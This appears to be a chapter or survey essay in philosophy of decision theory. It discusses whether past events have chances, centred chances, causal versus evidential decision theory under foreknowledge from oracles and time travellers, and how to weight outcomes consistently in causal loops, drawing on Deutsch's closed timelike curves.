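The causal view threatens to be circular for anyone who, like Lewis, explains causation partly in terms of chance. They would need to know the chances to say what causes what, but on the causal view, which events still have chances depends on what causes what. Cusbert's conclusion that chance is more closely related to the direction of causation than to the direction of time is therefore easiest to accept for someone who already has an independent account of causation. Price and Liu's argument about "Click!" showed that a causal decision theorist needs such an account anyway.

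### The case for tying chance to time

Lewis argued for the temporal view from the Principal Principle, his rule for matching credence to known chance. The rule does not apply to people with information that bypasses the chances, and Lewis assumed that facts about the past are never information of that kind. Carl Hoefer disagrees, saying that if a fair coin landed tails at noon yesterday, its chance of having landed heads is still 1/2. In his view, we are sure it didn't land heads only because we have seen the result, and that information bypasses the chance. Eagle thinks neither side can win this argument, because nobody can tell which facts bypass the chances without first deciding whether past events have chances.

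Part of the disagreement may be about which probability "chance" refers to. Jenann Ismael, in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, distinguishes the general probability that an arbitrary roll of two fair dice comes up double six, which never changes, from the single-case probability that a particular roll does, which changes over time. Hoefer's lasting 1/2 resembles the general probability. But Ismael holds that general probabilities bear on credence only through single-case ones, and a chooser has to weigh the results of a particular act.

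Eagle gives a better argument for the temporal view, building on work by James Joyce. Two weather forecasters, Alice and Bob, are each 50% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Alice knows that the chance of sun is 0.5, while Bob has no idea what the chance is. They then learn that the last ten days were sunny. Bob becomes more confident of sun, because a sunny spell is evidence that the chance of sun is high. Alice rightly keeps her credence the same, even though past weather is generally relevant to future weather. According to Eagle, this is because the chance she knows already takes account of every past event that is causally relevant to tomorrow's weather.

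He writes the chance at time t as

Ch_t(X) = Ch(X | R_t)

where Ch is an initial probability function supplied by the laws of nature and R_t is the information about causally relevant events that have occurred by t. Nearly everything in the past is relevant to something still to come, and so belongs to R_t. If X is in R_t, then its probability given R_t is 1.

Eagle's second argument is based on the observation that it sounds contradictory to say that something can happen but has no chance of happening. He takes this to show that an event has some chance exactly when it can happen. When people say what can happen, they normally hold the past fixed. A coin that landed tails yesterday cannot now have landed heads, so heads has no chance.

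Both arguments use causation to explain why time matters, and Eagle accepts that past events could therefore have chances if causation ran backward. If you tossed a fair coin as you stepped into a time machine bound for the distant past, the coin would land long before you tossed it, yet it could land either way, with equal chances. Eagle also says that some past events have real chances if Price's retrocausal interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. He claims only that the past is not chancy in the actual world and in worlds with similar laws and causal dependencies, where he thinks there is no good evidence of backward causation.

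Hoefer also objects that if past and future are equally real, an event's chance should not change merely because the event is now past. Eagle replies that an event's being past matters only because present events cannot influence it. "The chance of heads" refers to different probability functions at different times, much as "the prime minister" refers to different people. This is a good reply to Hoefer, but it gives no reason to treat an event as settled if a present act does influence it.

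Some physics seems to give past events chances without backward causation. Christopher Meacham points out that statistical mechanics assigns intermediate probabilities to past states of a system, relative to partial information about it. Eagle answers that these probabilities generally change when someone adds information about the causes of the state, whereas Alice's 50% did not change when she learned about the earlier weather. He concludes that most of them are useful guides to belief but not chances.

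The best defence of the temporal view therefore fails in exactly the cases where it would affect a decision. Even if backward causation never actually occurs, an agent may have some credence that it does, and the formula has to value her options in the worlds where it occurs.

### Centred chances

In all the calculations so far, the chance of a future event has depended only on what happens before it. Rabinowicz thinks that the chances used in decisions should also depend on what actually happens after the choice. Suppose a woman turns down a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. She would have won if she had taken the bet, provided that taking it would not have affected the toss. When she declined, the ordinary chance that she would win if she bet was 1/2, but Rabinowicz says that the centred chance, which takes the actual result into account, was 1.

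His general idea is to start from the ordinary chance and hold fixed everything that happens in a world independently of whether the agent takes the option. If she takes it in that world, he holds its actual results fixed too. The imaging function I(v,A)(w) gives the chance in world v that w would be the outcome if she took A. Chances are centred when I(v,A)(v) = 1 for every world v in which she takes A, so all of the probability stays on v itself. They are weakly centred when I(v,A)(v) is above zero for every such world. If a bettor accepts a bet and loses, her centred chance of winning was 0, however good the ordinary odds were.

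The centred chance need not be 0 or 1 if she does not take the option. Rabinowicz describes a bet on two coins, the first with a 1/2 chance of heads and the second with a 1/3 chance. The bettor wins if the coins match. A bookmaker tosses the first coin in any case, but tosses the second only if she accepts. Her ordinary chance of winning is

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2

where the first product is the chance of two heads and the second is the chance of two tails. Now suppose that she declines and the first coin lands heads. Had she accepted, that coin would still have landed heads, and she would have won if the second coin had done the same. Her centred chance of winning is therefore 1/3. Had the first coin landed tails, it would have been 2/3.

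Before the toss she doesn't know which of these it will be. If she is sure she will decline, she gives each a credence of 1/2, and the average is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as the ordinary chance. If she is sure she will accept, the centred chance will be 1 or 0, and she gives each a credence of 1/2, so the average is again 1/2. In normal cases, centring changes an option's value in a particular world but not its expected value.

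Centred chance is surprisingly hard to define. Sobel proposed that if the agent takes the option, the centred chance of an outcome is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and that if she doesn't take the option, it is the ordinary chance. This gives the wrong result for the two-coin bet, where the ordinary chance is 1/2 but the centred chance is 1/3. On Rabinowicz's own definition, which he credits to John Broome, the centred chance is the value the ordinary chance settles on as time goes to infinity. For example, if someone bets that three tosses will all land heads, and the first two do but the third lands tails, the chance of winning rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 and then drops to 0 for good, so the centred chance was 0.

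Staffan Angere found a counterexample. In an infinite series of fair coin tosses, the chance of getting at least one head is 1 at the start and after every toss. But every toss could land tails, and in that world the centred chance of a head should be 0. Rabinowicz admits he has no answer, though he thinks the idea of centred chance is clear enough to use without an exact definition.

The definition also fails for backward causes if the ordinary chances in it are relative to times. Suppose the chief does not dance and the men were cowards. The ordinary chance of bravery is 0 from the hunt onwards, so it settles on 0 even on the supposition that he danced, and dancing again loses by 10. Rabinowicz's informal idea does better because it holds fixed only what is independent of the dance. The men's bravery depends on the dance, so the chance of bravery if he had danced is still 0.8. The scores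 are then 70 and 20 again, however likely he thinks it is that he will dance.

### Rabinowicz's theorem and Lewis's reply

Lewis thought that he and Sobel had stated much the same theory in different words. To show this, he tried to define Sobel's chances using the agent's credences. Let S_v be the set of worlds that have the same chances as v for every option. Lewis equated I(v,A)(w) with C(w|AS_v), the agent's credence that w is actual, given that she takes A and that those chances hold. This substitution turns Sobel's formula into Lewis's.

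The conditional credence exists only if there is at least one world where she takes A and the chances are the same as in v. Rabinowicz proved in 1982 that if there is such a world and chances are centred, every chance in v given A is 0 or 1.

1. Let u be a world in which she takes A and the chances are the same as in v.
2. Because she takes A in u, centring says that the chance in u of ending up in u, given A, is 1.
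3. Because v has the same chances as u, the chance in v of ending up in u, given A, is also 1.
4. The chances in v of all the possible outcome worlds, given A, add up to 1. Since u has all of it, every other world has 0.

An untossed coin raises a problem for the reduction. The coin's centred chance of landing heads if tossed may well be 1/2. If so, the reduction requires a world where someone tosses the coin and that chance is still 1/2. No such world exists, because in any world where someone tosses the coin, it lands heads or tails, so its centred chance of heads is 1 or 0. Anyone who accepts the reduction must therefore either give up centring or accept that there is always a definite fact about what each option would lead to, as if nothing were left to chance.

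Lewis answered in a letter that he had never meant chances to be centred. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin and it will land heads. Lewis accepted that it would land heads if tossed, since that is what is going to happen. He denied that this made the chance of heads 100%, because in ordinary talk a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads even when it lands heads. He therefore centred counterfactuals but only weakly centred chances, and he rejected Sobel's rule that "if A, then it would be that B" is true exactly when B has a 100% chance given A. Step 2 therefore fails, and the theorem does not apply.

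He also found centred chances odd in themselves, because they make chances depend on chance. Before a toss the chance of heads is 1/2, but the toss leads to a world where that chance is either 1 or 0. Rabinowicz accepts this as a normal consequence of centring.

Rabinowicz thinks Lewis's letter does not resolve the original difficulty. Sobel had held that someone might reasonably centre chances without thinking that every option has a definite result, and Lewis's reduction makes that position incoherent. Lewis can consistently reject the position, but then his formula is not a neutral restatement of Sobel's. However, the theorem does not show that Lewis's formula gives bad advice. In the two-coin bet, for example, ordinary and centred chances give the same expected value.

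Rabinowicz's positive argument for centring comes from ethics. An act-utilitarian, who judges acts by the value of their consequences, will say that someone who took a bet and lost acted wrongly because he lost, even if the odds were good. If an act's value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its chance, then the chance of losing must have been 1. Rabinowicz argues that decision theory should use the same chances, since expected value averages over how good an act might turn out to be.

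On this view, whether an act is right depends on whether the agent performs it. Suppose a man can pay 1 for an even chance of receiving 5, and nobody will toss the coin unless he bets. He bets and loses, so the utility of betting was −1 and betting was wrong. But if he had abstained, there would have been no toss, and the utility of betting would have been 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−1) = 3/2, so betting would have been right. Erik Carlson objects that such a theory cannot guide deliberation, since the agent would have to know what he is going to do before he could work out what he ought to do. Rabinowicz finds this worrying but thinks we could get used to it, because the expected value of an option does not depend on which option the agent in fact takes. The expected value may depend on which option he expects to take, if he has information about how a chance process will turn out, as in Lewis's example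 of a man who knows he will survive a battle and wonders whether to buy armour.

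## Choosing with information from the future

Lewis's man knows how a battle will turn out for him before it begins. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow calls this foreknowledge, which is knowledge caused by the future event it is about. Knowing that snow will fall in Toronto next winter doesn't count, because people infer it from past winters. Gallow has an "oracle" deliver the news. The oracle might be a time traveller or the owner of a working crystal ball, as long as she is usually right and her reports are caused by the events they describe.

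An oracle can tell an agent how a chance process will end even when the chances leave the outcome open. Her report can also turn the agent's choice into evidence about an earlier fact that the choice does not influence, if the choice and the fact together bring about the event she reports.

### Armour for a battle you will survive

Lewis described the armour case in a 1982 letter, which Rabinowicz prints. Spending all you have on armour would greatly raise your chance of surviving tomorrow's battle, but would leave you poor. You have learned from trustworthy news of the future that you will survive, but not whether you will have bought the armour. Lewis had no idea whether buying it was rational and thought there were excellent reasons both ways. He did not think the appeal of saving the money was just the one-boxer's mistake in Newcomb's problem again.

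Some illustrative numbers bring out the conflict. Let surviving with your money be worth 100, surviving poor 60 and dying 0, and let the chance of survival be 0.9 with armour and 0.1 without. If the chances supply the weights, then

U(buy) = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54

U(don't buy) = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

If you instead give survival a weight of 1 under both options, because you are certain of it, buying scores 60 and not buying scores 100.

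EDT uses the weights based on the news. Lewis's own formula would too, as Rabinowicz points out, because someone who is certain of surviving is certain of it given any option and any dependency hypothesis. Rabinowicz adds that the evidential argument relies on this certainty. If you have any doubt about the news, learning that you won't buy the armour can lower your credence in survival. But saving the money still has the higher evidential score if the doubt is small. With the numbers above, and assuming the oracle is equally accurate about people who survive and people who die, it scores higher if she is right more than about 93% of the time.

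The case for saving the money sounds like the argument for staying in bed during an air raid, except that you know you will live, while someone in an air raid doesn't know whether they will. But you don't know that you would live whether or not you bought the armour. If you buy it, it may well be the reason you survive.

Gallow imagines watching a friend make this choice. Whether or not the friend buys the armour, he has picked the better option. If he buys it, it probably saves his life, since he would have had a 90% chance of dying without it. If he doesn't, he survives anyway, and buying it would have cost him his savings and exposed him to a 10% risk of death.

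A causal theorist who uses centred chances gets the same result. Let q be your credence, after the news, that you will buy the armour. In worlds where you buy it and survive, the centred chance of surviving with armour is 1 and the chance of surviving without it is 0.1. In worlds where you don't buy it and survive, these chances are 0.9 and 1. The scores are

U(buy) = 60q + 54(1 − q) = 54 + 6q

U(don't buy) = 10q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 90q

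Buying is better when q is above about 48%. Learning that you will survive raises q, as Rabinowicz notes, because people who buy armour are more likely to survive. If you were 10% confident beforehand that you would buy it, the news should make you 50% confident. The scores are then 57 for buying and 55 for not buying.

### The Principal Principle and inadmissible evidence

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, your credence in an outcome should match its known chance, unless you have information that bears on the outcome other than through its chance. Lewis called such information inadmissible evidence, and the standard example is an oracle's report. He gave the case of a coin that you know is fair but also know will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. He thought being only 50% confident of heads on one of those tosses would be an "obvious blunder".

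Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that this view of evidence conflicts with Lewis's CDT. He imagines that God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. A bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25 if you go by the chances, but $1 and $49.50 if you go by Satan's evidence. Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence implies that you should bet on tails.

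Price then adds the option of not betting. If you don't bet, the coin lands tails only half the time, so Satan's 99% is conditional on your choosing to bet. Lewis's formula needs credences that are not conditional on what you choose, and Price says that the only such credence available is 50%. CDT would then recommend heads. If Lewis bet on heads in both games, he would be ignoring inadmissible evidence in the first. If he bet on tails in both, he would be going against CDT in the second. If he switched from tails to heads, he would be changing his bet because of an extra option that nobody would want.

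A causal theorist can avoid this problem by working out the unconditional credence in heads. If c is your credence that you will bet, your credence in heads is 0.01c + 0.5(1 − c). Betting on tails has the higher causal score when your credence in heads is below 1/3, which happens when c is above about 34%. Hardly anyone turns down a free bet, so c should be close to 1, and CDT recommends tails in both games.

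Another of Price's games is harder to deal with. God offers you an opaque box that will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take a visible $1,000. Satan's crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The evidential scores are 990,000 and 11,000, as in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist will say that your choice has no effect on the coin, so you should take the extra $1,000.

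Lewis's formula doesn't support that advice, however. When outcomes depend on chance, his dependency hypotheses state the chances that each option would produce. Here you are certain of one such hypothesis, that the coin has a 50% chance of landing tails whatever you do. So C(K) is 1, and U(A) equals V(AK), which equals V(A). The causal formula therefore gives the same scores as the evidential one and recommends taking one box, just as it recommends saving the money in the armour case.

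Lewis set such cases aside, calling them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Price objects that this gives up on some of the cases where the conflict between CDT and EDT matters most. His criticism of Lewis's formula is fair, but a causal theorist could avoid it by using a different formula.

### Price's remedy

Price borrows his solution from the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on how evidence bears on events. Hall holds that no evidence is inadmissible. If Satan's information should make you 99% confident of tails, then the chance of tails given that information is 99%. Price treats causation in the same way. He proposes that an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert, working out the act's evidential score for someone deciding whether to perform it, would count the act as evidence about the outcome. On this account, taking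 one box in the midnight game causes the coin to land tails, so CDT and EDT agree.

Price denies that this implies giving up cigarettes can cause someone to lack the smoking gene. He thinks a correlation between an act and an earlier condition usually disappears from the point of view of the person deciding. To test whether it does, he imagines a random device assigning people to the options. People assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as anyone else, so nobody should give up smoking to avoid having it. If Newcomb's predictor can see the future, people assigned to take one box would still find the million, and Price recommends taking one box. A more realistic predictor would fail to predict random choices, and in that case Price recommends taking both.

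Price doesn't insist on this use of the word "cause". Someone may keep the ordinary meaning, but he thinks they must then accept that it is sometimes rational to go against CDT, just as Lewis accepted that credence should sometimes depart from chance.

### The sticker case

Gallow uses a case about Christmas gifts to show how news from the future can correlate a choice with a past fact that the choice does not cause. Two gifts from Santa are under the tree on Christmas Eve, one for you and one for your sister. One contains this year's hottest toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, but the sticker doesn't affect who opens which gift. An oracle tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

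In 400 imaginary families, the place of the sticker has nothing to do with what Santa did, and each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. The oracle says "toy" to the 200 families whose sticker ends up on the toy, and "coal" to the other 200. Across all 400, a sticker on your own gift is no evidence about what is inside. But in the families that hear "toy", the gift with the sticker always contains the toy. The sticker's place and Santa's decision together determine the oracle's report, so they are correlated once you know the report, although neither influences the other.

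Gallow writes the imaging function for each option as a matrix. Each row is a world you might be in, each column is an outcome world, and the entry is the probability that this outcome would result if you took the option. In the labels below, the first word is what Santa put in your gift, and the second says whose gift has the sticker. This is the matrix for putting the sticker on your own gift:

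| Starting world | Toy, yours | Toy, hers | Coal, yours | Coal, hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, yours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy, hers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coal, yours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coal, hers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the matrix for putting it on your sister's gift, every 1 is one column further right. Neither option moves credence between worlds where you have the toy and worlds where you have the coal.

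Let getting the toy be worth 1 and getting the coal 0, so that the four worlds have values 1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying either matrix by these values gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 again, which are the values of the option in each starting world. After the oracle's news, only "toy, yours" and "coal, hers" remain possible. If q is your credence that you will put the sticker on your own gift, your credences in the four worlds are q, 0, 0 and 1 − q. Both options therefore have the causal score

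U = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Under EDT, putting the sticker on your own gift scores 1 and putting it on your sister's scores 0. Gallow thinks the two options should tie, and asks what you would think if your sister were choosing and you could see inside the gifts. Suppose she values the toy at $100 and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. If she paid, you would see her waste $90, whichever gift had the toy.

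Gallow supposes that you choose independently of the oracle's report, so if you had put the sticker on the coal, the oracle would have said "coal" or been wrong. One might object that the oracle has already spoken. If you had put the sticker on your sister's gift, the oracle would still have said "toy", so Santa would have given the toy to your sister. Gallow agrees that people usually hold fixed whatever helped to cause a choice when they ask what would have happened otherwise. But here your choice affects the outcome, the outcome causes the report, and the report may influence your choice. Your choice is therefore among its own causes, and nobody can hold all of them fixed while changing it.

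John Roberts, in an unpublished manuscript that Gallow discusses, takes the opposite view. He thinks someone who wants the toy can rationally use the sticker to get it, and concludes that putting the sticker on your own gift causes Santa to have put the toy there. Gallow says that Price agrees. If they are right, the true dependency hypothesis is that the toy is wherever you put the sticker, and CDT scores the options at 1 and 0, as EDT does.

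The 400 families are evidence against Roberts. If the oracle had said "coal", his reasoning would lead you to put the sticker on your sister's gift, so the sticker's effect on what Santa did would depend on what the oracle says. Price's random test doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't determine which group to count. If a coin toss places each sticker, stickers and toys still match in every family that hears "toy", but they are unrelated across all the families. Dummett relied on a backward cause only where he could find no other explanation. Here the match has another explanation, because the oracle says "toy" only to families in which the sticker and the toy match.

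### Where the news enters the calculation

Gallow's answer depends on holding fixed whatever your choice does not influence. A simpler bet shows why a causal theorist needs that rule. You can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says it will land tails. If you weight the outcomes by their chances, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, whatever the oracle says. Hall would say the chance of tails is no longer 50%. Gallow leaves it at 50% but requires the imaging function to satisfy Causal Independence. If your choice does not influence whether something happens, the function must not move credence between worlds where it happens and worlds where it doesn't. You are certain the coin will land tails, and betting does not influence the coin, so all your credence stays on tails and betting is worth −$50.

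Causal Independence also helps the causal theorist in Price's midnight game. How the coin lands does not depend on how many boxes you take, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. But Causal Independence doesn't settle the armour case, because your survival depends on whether you buy the armour.

CDT first updates the agent's credences on everything she has learned and then supposes that she takes an option. Christopher Hitchcock proposes reversing these two steps. In the sticker case, you start with a credence of 1/4 in each world. If you suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, your credences become 1/2 in "toy, yours" and 1/2 in "coal, yours". The oracle's news then rules out the coal, so this option scores 1, while putting the sticker on your sister's gift scores 0. The order matters only when the agent has evidence about something that her choice affects. Gallow says that in those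 cases Hitchcock is essentially siding with the evidential theorist.

Reuben Stern evaluates each option by supposing both that you take it and that the oracle's news is true, as if the event she reports would happen whatever you did. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle says that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well enjoy the cigarettes. Gallow replies that if nothing else blackens lungs, yours will blacken only because you smoke, so if you find yourself not smoking, you should conclude that the oracle was wrong or that you misunderstood her.

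The problem is clearer in a choice between $1 and $100, where the oracle tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fixed while supposing that you take the $1, you end up $100 richer whichever you take, so Stern's rule permits taking the $1. This objection seems decisive, since the news is true only because you are going to take the $100.

With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the rules give these scores in the armour case:

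| Rule | Use of the news | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chances as weights | Ignore it | 54 | 10 |
| Centred chances | Update on it, then suppose the option | 54 + 6q | 100 − 90q |
| Hitchcock | Suppose the option, then update on it | 60 | 100 |
| Stern | Suppose the option and the news together | 60 | 100 |

Adam Bales argues that the armour case does not threaten CDT because different imaging functions can produce whichever verdict a causal theorist prefers. Gallow objects that the functions Bales uses to get a firm verdict in either direction violate centring or Causal Independence, and so lead to bad recommendations in other cases. For example, with a function that violates Causal Independence, CDT can recommend the bet on heads that the oracle has said you will lose.

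In the case against violating centring, you must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin has a 2/3 chance of tails, and no money depends on it. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Without centring, flipping the black coin scores 60 − 30 = $30, even if you are certain that you will flip it and so lose $90.

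Gallow concludes that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT. In the armour case, which option is better can still depend on which one you expect to take. Gallow considers this a fault in CDT, but one that also appears in older problems involving only an ordinary predictor. The conclusion applies to versions of CDT that satisfy both centring and Causal Independence, and Gallow doesn't extend it to Lewis's version.

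### Messages from time travellers

Nikk Effingham argues that information from time travellers should lead causal theorists to make the same choices as evidential theorists. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) discusses one of his cases. Effingham's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change what is going to happen, so war looks likely. But someone could also bring about the visit by using torture or hypnosis to convince the present Effingham that a war has taken place, poisoning him with polonium, and sending him back in time to deliver the message. Effingham thinks it would be rational to do this.

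The poisoner would cause the visitor's testimony, so he would be doing more than arranging to receive good news. But that doesn't mean he would prevent a war, because a war and the poisoning are two possible causes of the same testimony. This case therefore has much the same structure as the sticker case.

Suppose that peace is worth 100, war is worth 0 and the poisoning costs 10, and let p be the poisoner's credence in peace. If the poisoning has no influence on whether there is a war, then

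U(poison) = 100p − 10

U(don't poison) = 100p

Poisoning therefore has the lower causal score for every p. Under EDT, not poisoning scores 0, because without the poisoning only a real war could explain the visitor. Poisoning has the higher evidential score if it would make the poisoner more than 10% confident of peace.

Effingham replies that peace does depend on the poisoning. He starts from the fact that nobody should bet on a time traveller to kill his grandfather in the past, since some accident is bound to stop him. He infers that when we ask what would happen if someone acted, we should count every impossible world as further away than even the most improbable possible one. An act can then make a difference to events it has no physical connection to, and he thinks a causal theorist should treat this as causation.

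Bourne and Caddick Bourne test this argument on another of Effingham's cases, taken from Daniel Nolan. A time traveller visits an archaeological dig in the past where he can keep whatever he finds, and he badly wants a particular statue. A newspaper from the next day says that someone with one thumb found it. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and the traveller has a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks the traveller should cut off one of his own thumbs.

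If the newspaper is right, the time traveller can't find the statue while he still has both thumbs. But that doesn't mean he would find it if he cut one off, because somebody else with one thumb might find it. Effingham could rule this out by also holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. But that fact and the newspaper report together already entail that the time traveller will find the statue and lose a thumb. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think he could then simply search for the statue, pleased that he will find it but sorry that he will lose a thumb.

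They say that the same objection applies to the war case, but Effingham has a better reply there. If the poisoning explains the visitor, peace may be much more likely than a war that happens anyway. The weak point is his account of what would happen without the poisoning. Peace depends on the poisoning only if the visitor would still appear without it and give the same testimony, so that there would have to be a war. Gallow rejects the equivalent claim in the sticker case, that the oracle would still say "toy" wherever you put the sticker.

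Bourne and Caddick Bourne think Newcomb problems can't show which theory is right, and they do not conclude that CDT is correct. Each side misses out on something by following its own standards, and so looks absurd to the other. They compare this to someone who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder, then trips and loses his keys down a drain. He looks ridiculous even though he made no mistake in his reasoning.

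They take this tolerance too far when they apply it to a version of Newcomb's problem in which a mechanism receives an accurate record, sent from the future, of how many boxes the player takes. The mechanism puts the million in the opaque box only if the record shows that she took one box. They suggest that a causal theorist could reasonably try to take both, since an accident might leave her with only the opaque box and the million inside it. But the contents depend causally on what she takes. If f is the probability of such an accident, trying to take both has an expected payoff of 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − f). That is less than the 1,000,000 she gets by taking one box, unless the accident is certain.

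## Causal loops and the consistency of the weights

In the game with a record from the future, the player cannot see into the opaque box, so its contents don't influence what she takes. If the box were transparent, what she takes would determine the contents she sees, and seeing them could influence what she takes. This would be a causal loop, in which an event is among its own causes.

The number of possible histories depends on how she would respond. If she would take only that box whatever she saw, it must be full, and if she would take both whatever she saw, it must be empty. If she would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing nothing, either history is consistent, and the description of the game doesn't determine which one happens. If she would do the reverse, as in a bilking experiment, neither history is consistent.

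A causal loop also constrains the weights. When there is no loop, a theorist can start from the agent's credences about an earlier state and work forwards to her options and their outcomes. But in a loop, the probabilities of the earlier state determine the probabilities of her choices, which determine the probabilities of the earlier state, so the probabilities the theorist starts with must equal the ones that result from going around the loop.

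### One bit sent to the past

Suppose a device prints 0 or 1 at noon. At one o'clock the agent feeds a bit into it, and that is the bit it printed at noon. Let x be the probability that it prints 1. Between noon and one o'clock, a 0 becomes 1 with probability a, and a 1 becomes 0 with probability b. These changes might come from the agent's own decisions or from faulty equipment. The consistency condition is

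x = (1 − b)x + a(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the probability that a 1 goes in at one o'clock. A distribution that meets the condition is stable, because passing it through the process leaves it unchanged. If a and b are not both zero, the only solution is x = a/(a + b).

If the agent always returns the bit unchanged, a and b are both 0. The condition becomes x = x, which every distribution satisfies, so it leaves the weights undetermined. If she always flips the bit, a and b are both 1 and x must be 1/2, although neither a definite 0 nor a definite 1 is consistent. If she returns the bit with some noise, so that a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, the stable weight of a 1 is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

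Another rule starts with an even prior, runs the process, and keeps only the runs in which the bit that goes in matches the bit that came out. A 1 survives with probability 0.97 and a 0 with probability 0.99, so the weight of a 1 is

0.5 × 0.97 / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.495

Before noon, someone offers the agent either a sure 40 or a ticket that pays 100 if the device prints 1. Her choice does not affect the loop. The ticket is worth 25 by the stable distribution, so she should take the 40, but it is worth 49.5 if she keeps only consistent runs, so she should take the ticket.

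| 0 becomes 1 | 1 becomes 0 | Stable weight of a 1 | Weight of a 1 in consistent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.49995 |
| 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.49995 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

Very small error rates have a large effect on the stable distribution when the bit nearly always comes back unchanged, and on the consistent runs when the agent nearly always flips the bit.

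### Deutsch's stable states

The stable distribution comes from the physicist David Deutsch's work on closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain them, though nobody has observed one. Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, required a system to enter such a curve in the same quantum state in which it comes out:

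ρ = Tr_A[U(ρ ⊗ ρ_A)U†]

Here ρ is the state of the travelling system, ρ_A is the state of an ordinary system it meets, and U is their interaction. Tr_A removes the ordinary system from the description after the interaction. For one noisy bit, this reduces to the equation for x.

Deutsch proved that a process on a finite system always leaves at least one state unchanged. To find one, you can start with any state, apply the process repeatedly, and average the results. If the process flips a bit, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 averages to a 50:50 mix of 0 and 1. Applying the process once more to an average of many states drops the first state and adds a new one at the end, which hardly changes the average, so in the limit the process leaves the average unchanged.

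Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, point out that ordinary probabilities, without quantum mechanics, are enough to give a causal loop consistent weights. This is because every Markov chain, a process that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities, has a stable distribution. They apply this to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills her grandfather before he has children. If she does, she is never born, so nobody kills him, so she is born. In their solution, she is born with probability 1/2 and, if born, goes back and kills him. He is therefore killed with probability 1/2, so she is born with probability 1/2, as assumed.

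When several states are stable, Deutsch chooses the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that contains the least information. *Discontinuous quantum evolutions in the presence of closed timelike curves* (2009) explains that this state is unique because any mixture of stable states is also stable, and mixing two different states of equal entropy produces one with higher entropy. *Bell Correlations and the Common Future* (2017) applies the same condition and tie-break to classical information. For the bit that comes back unchanged, the tie-break gives 50:50, so the ticket is worth 50.

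Deutsch justifies the rule with a puzzle about knowledge. A time traveller shows a mathematician the proof of a theorem, the mathematician publishes it, and the traveller later learns it from the publication. This history is consistent, but nobody thought of the proof. Deutsch holds that knowledge arises only through evolution or rational thought, so he wants a loop to contain no information beyond what the initial conditions supply. He regards the rule as a testable claim about physics. If it is true, the chance of a 1 is 50%, and an agent who knows this should set her credence to 50%. If it isn't, she might still choose 50% because she has no reason to favour either value, but she would have a weaker argument against someone who chose 70%.

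### Loops that find answers

The tie-break has no effect when only one state is stable, and that state may contain a lot of information. Aaronson and Watrous describe a search that uses such a state. To apply it to a lock with 1,000 possible codes, you would try the code that arrives from the future. If it opens the lock, you send the same code back in time. If it doesn't, you send the next one, returning to the first code after the last. Any weight on a wrong code would move to the next, so the only stable distribution puts all its weight on the right one. You therefore open the lock on the first attempt, even though nobody has searched for the code.

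They prove, much more generally, that a computer with a closed timelike curve could efficiently solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In their construction, the process advances a computation by one step and carries a bit for the answer. After the last step, it sets that bit to the result and returns to the beginning. The only stable distribution gives every step equal probability, and at every step the bit already holds the right answer.

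They need no tie-break, because they count a problem as solved only if every stable distribution gives the same answer. A cautious agent could adopt a similar standard and prefer an option only if it scored higher under every stable distribution. When the bit comes back unchanged, the ticket could be worth anything from 0 to 100, so this standard would not rank it against a sure 40.

Deutsch expected noise to spoil most searches of this kind. Suppose the travelling number has a probability ε of changing to a random one on each trip, and the search has to pass through all 2ⁿ possibilities. For large n, the weight on the right answer is only about 1/(2ⁿε), or about 0.1% with a million possibilities and an error rate of one in a thousand. Aaronson and Watrous reply that error correction could in principle make the errors small enough.

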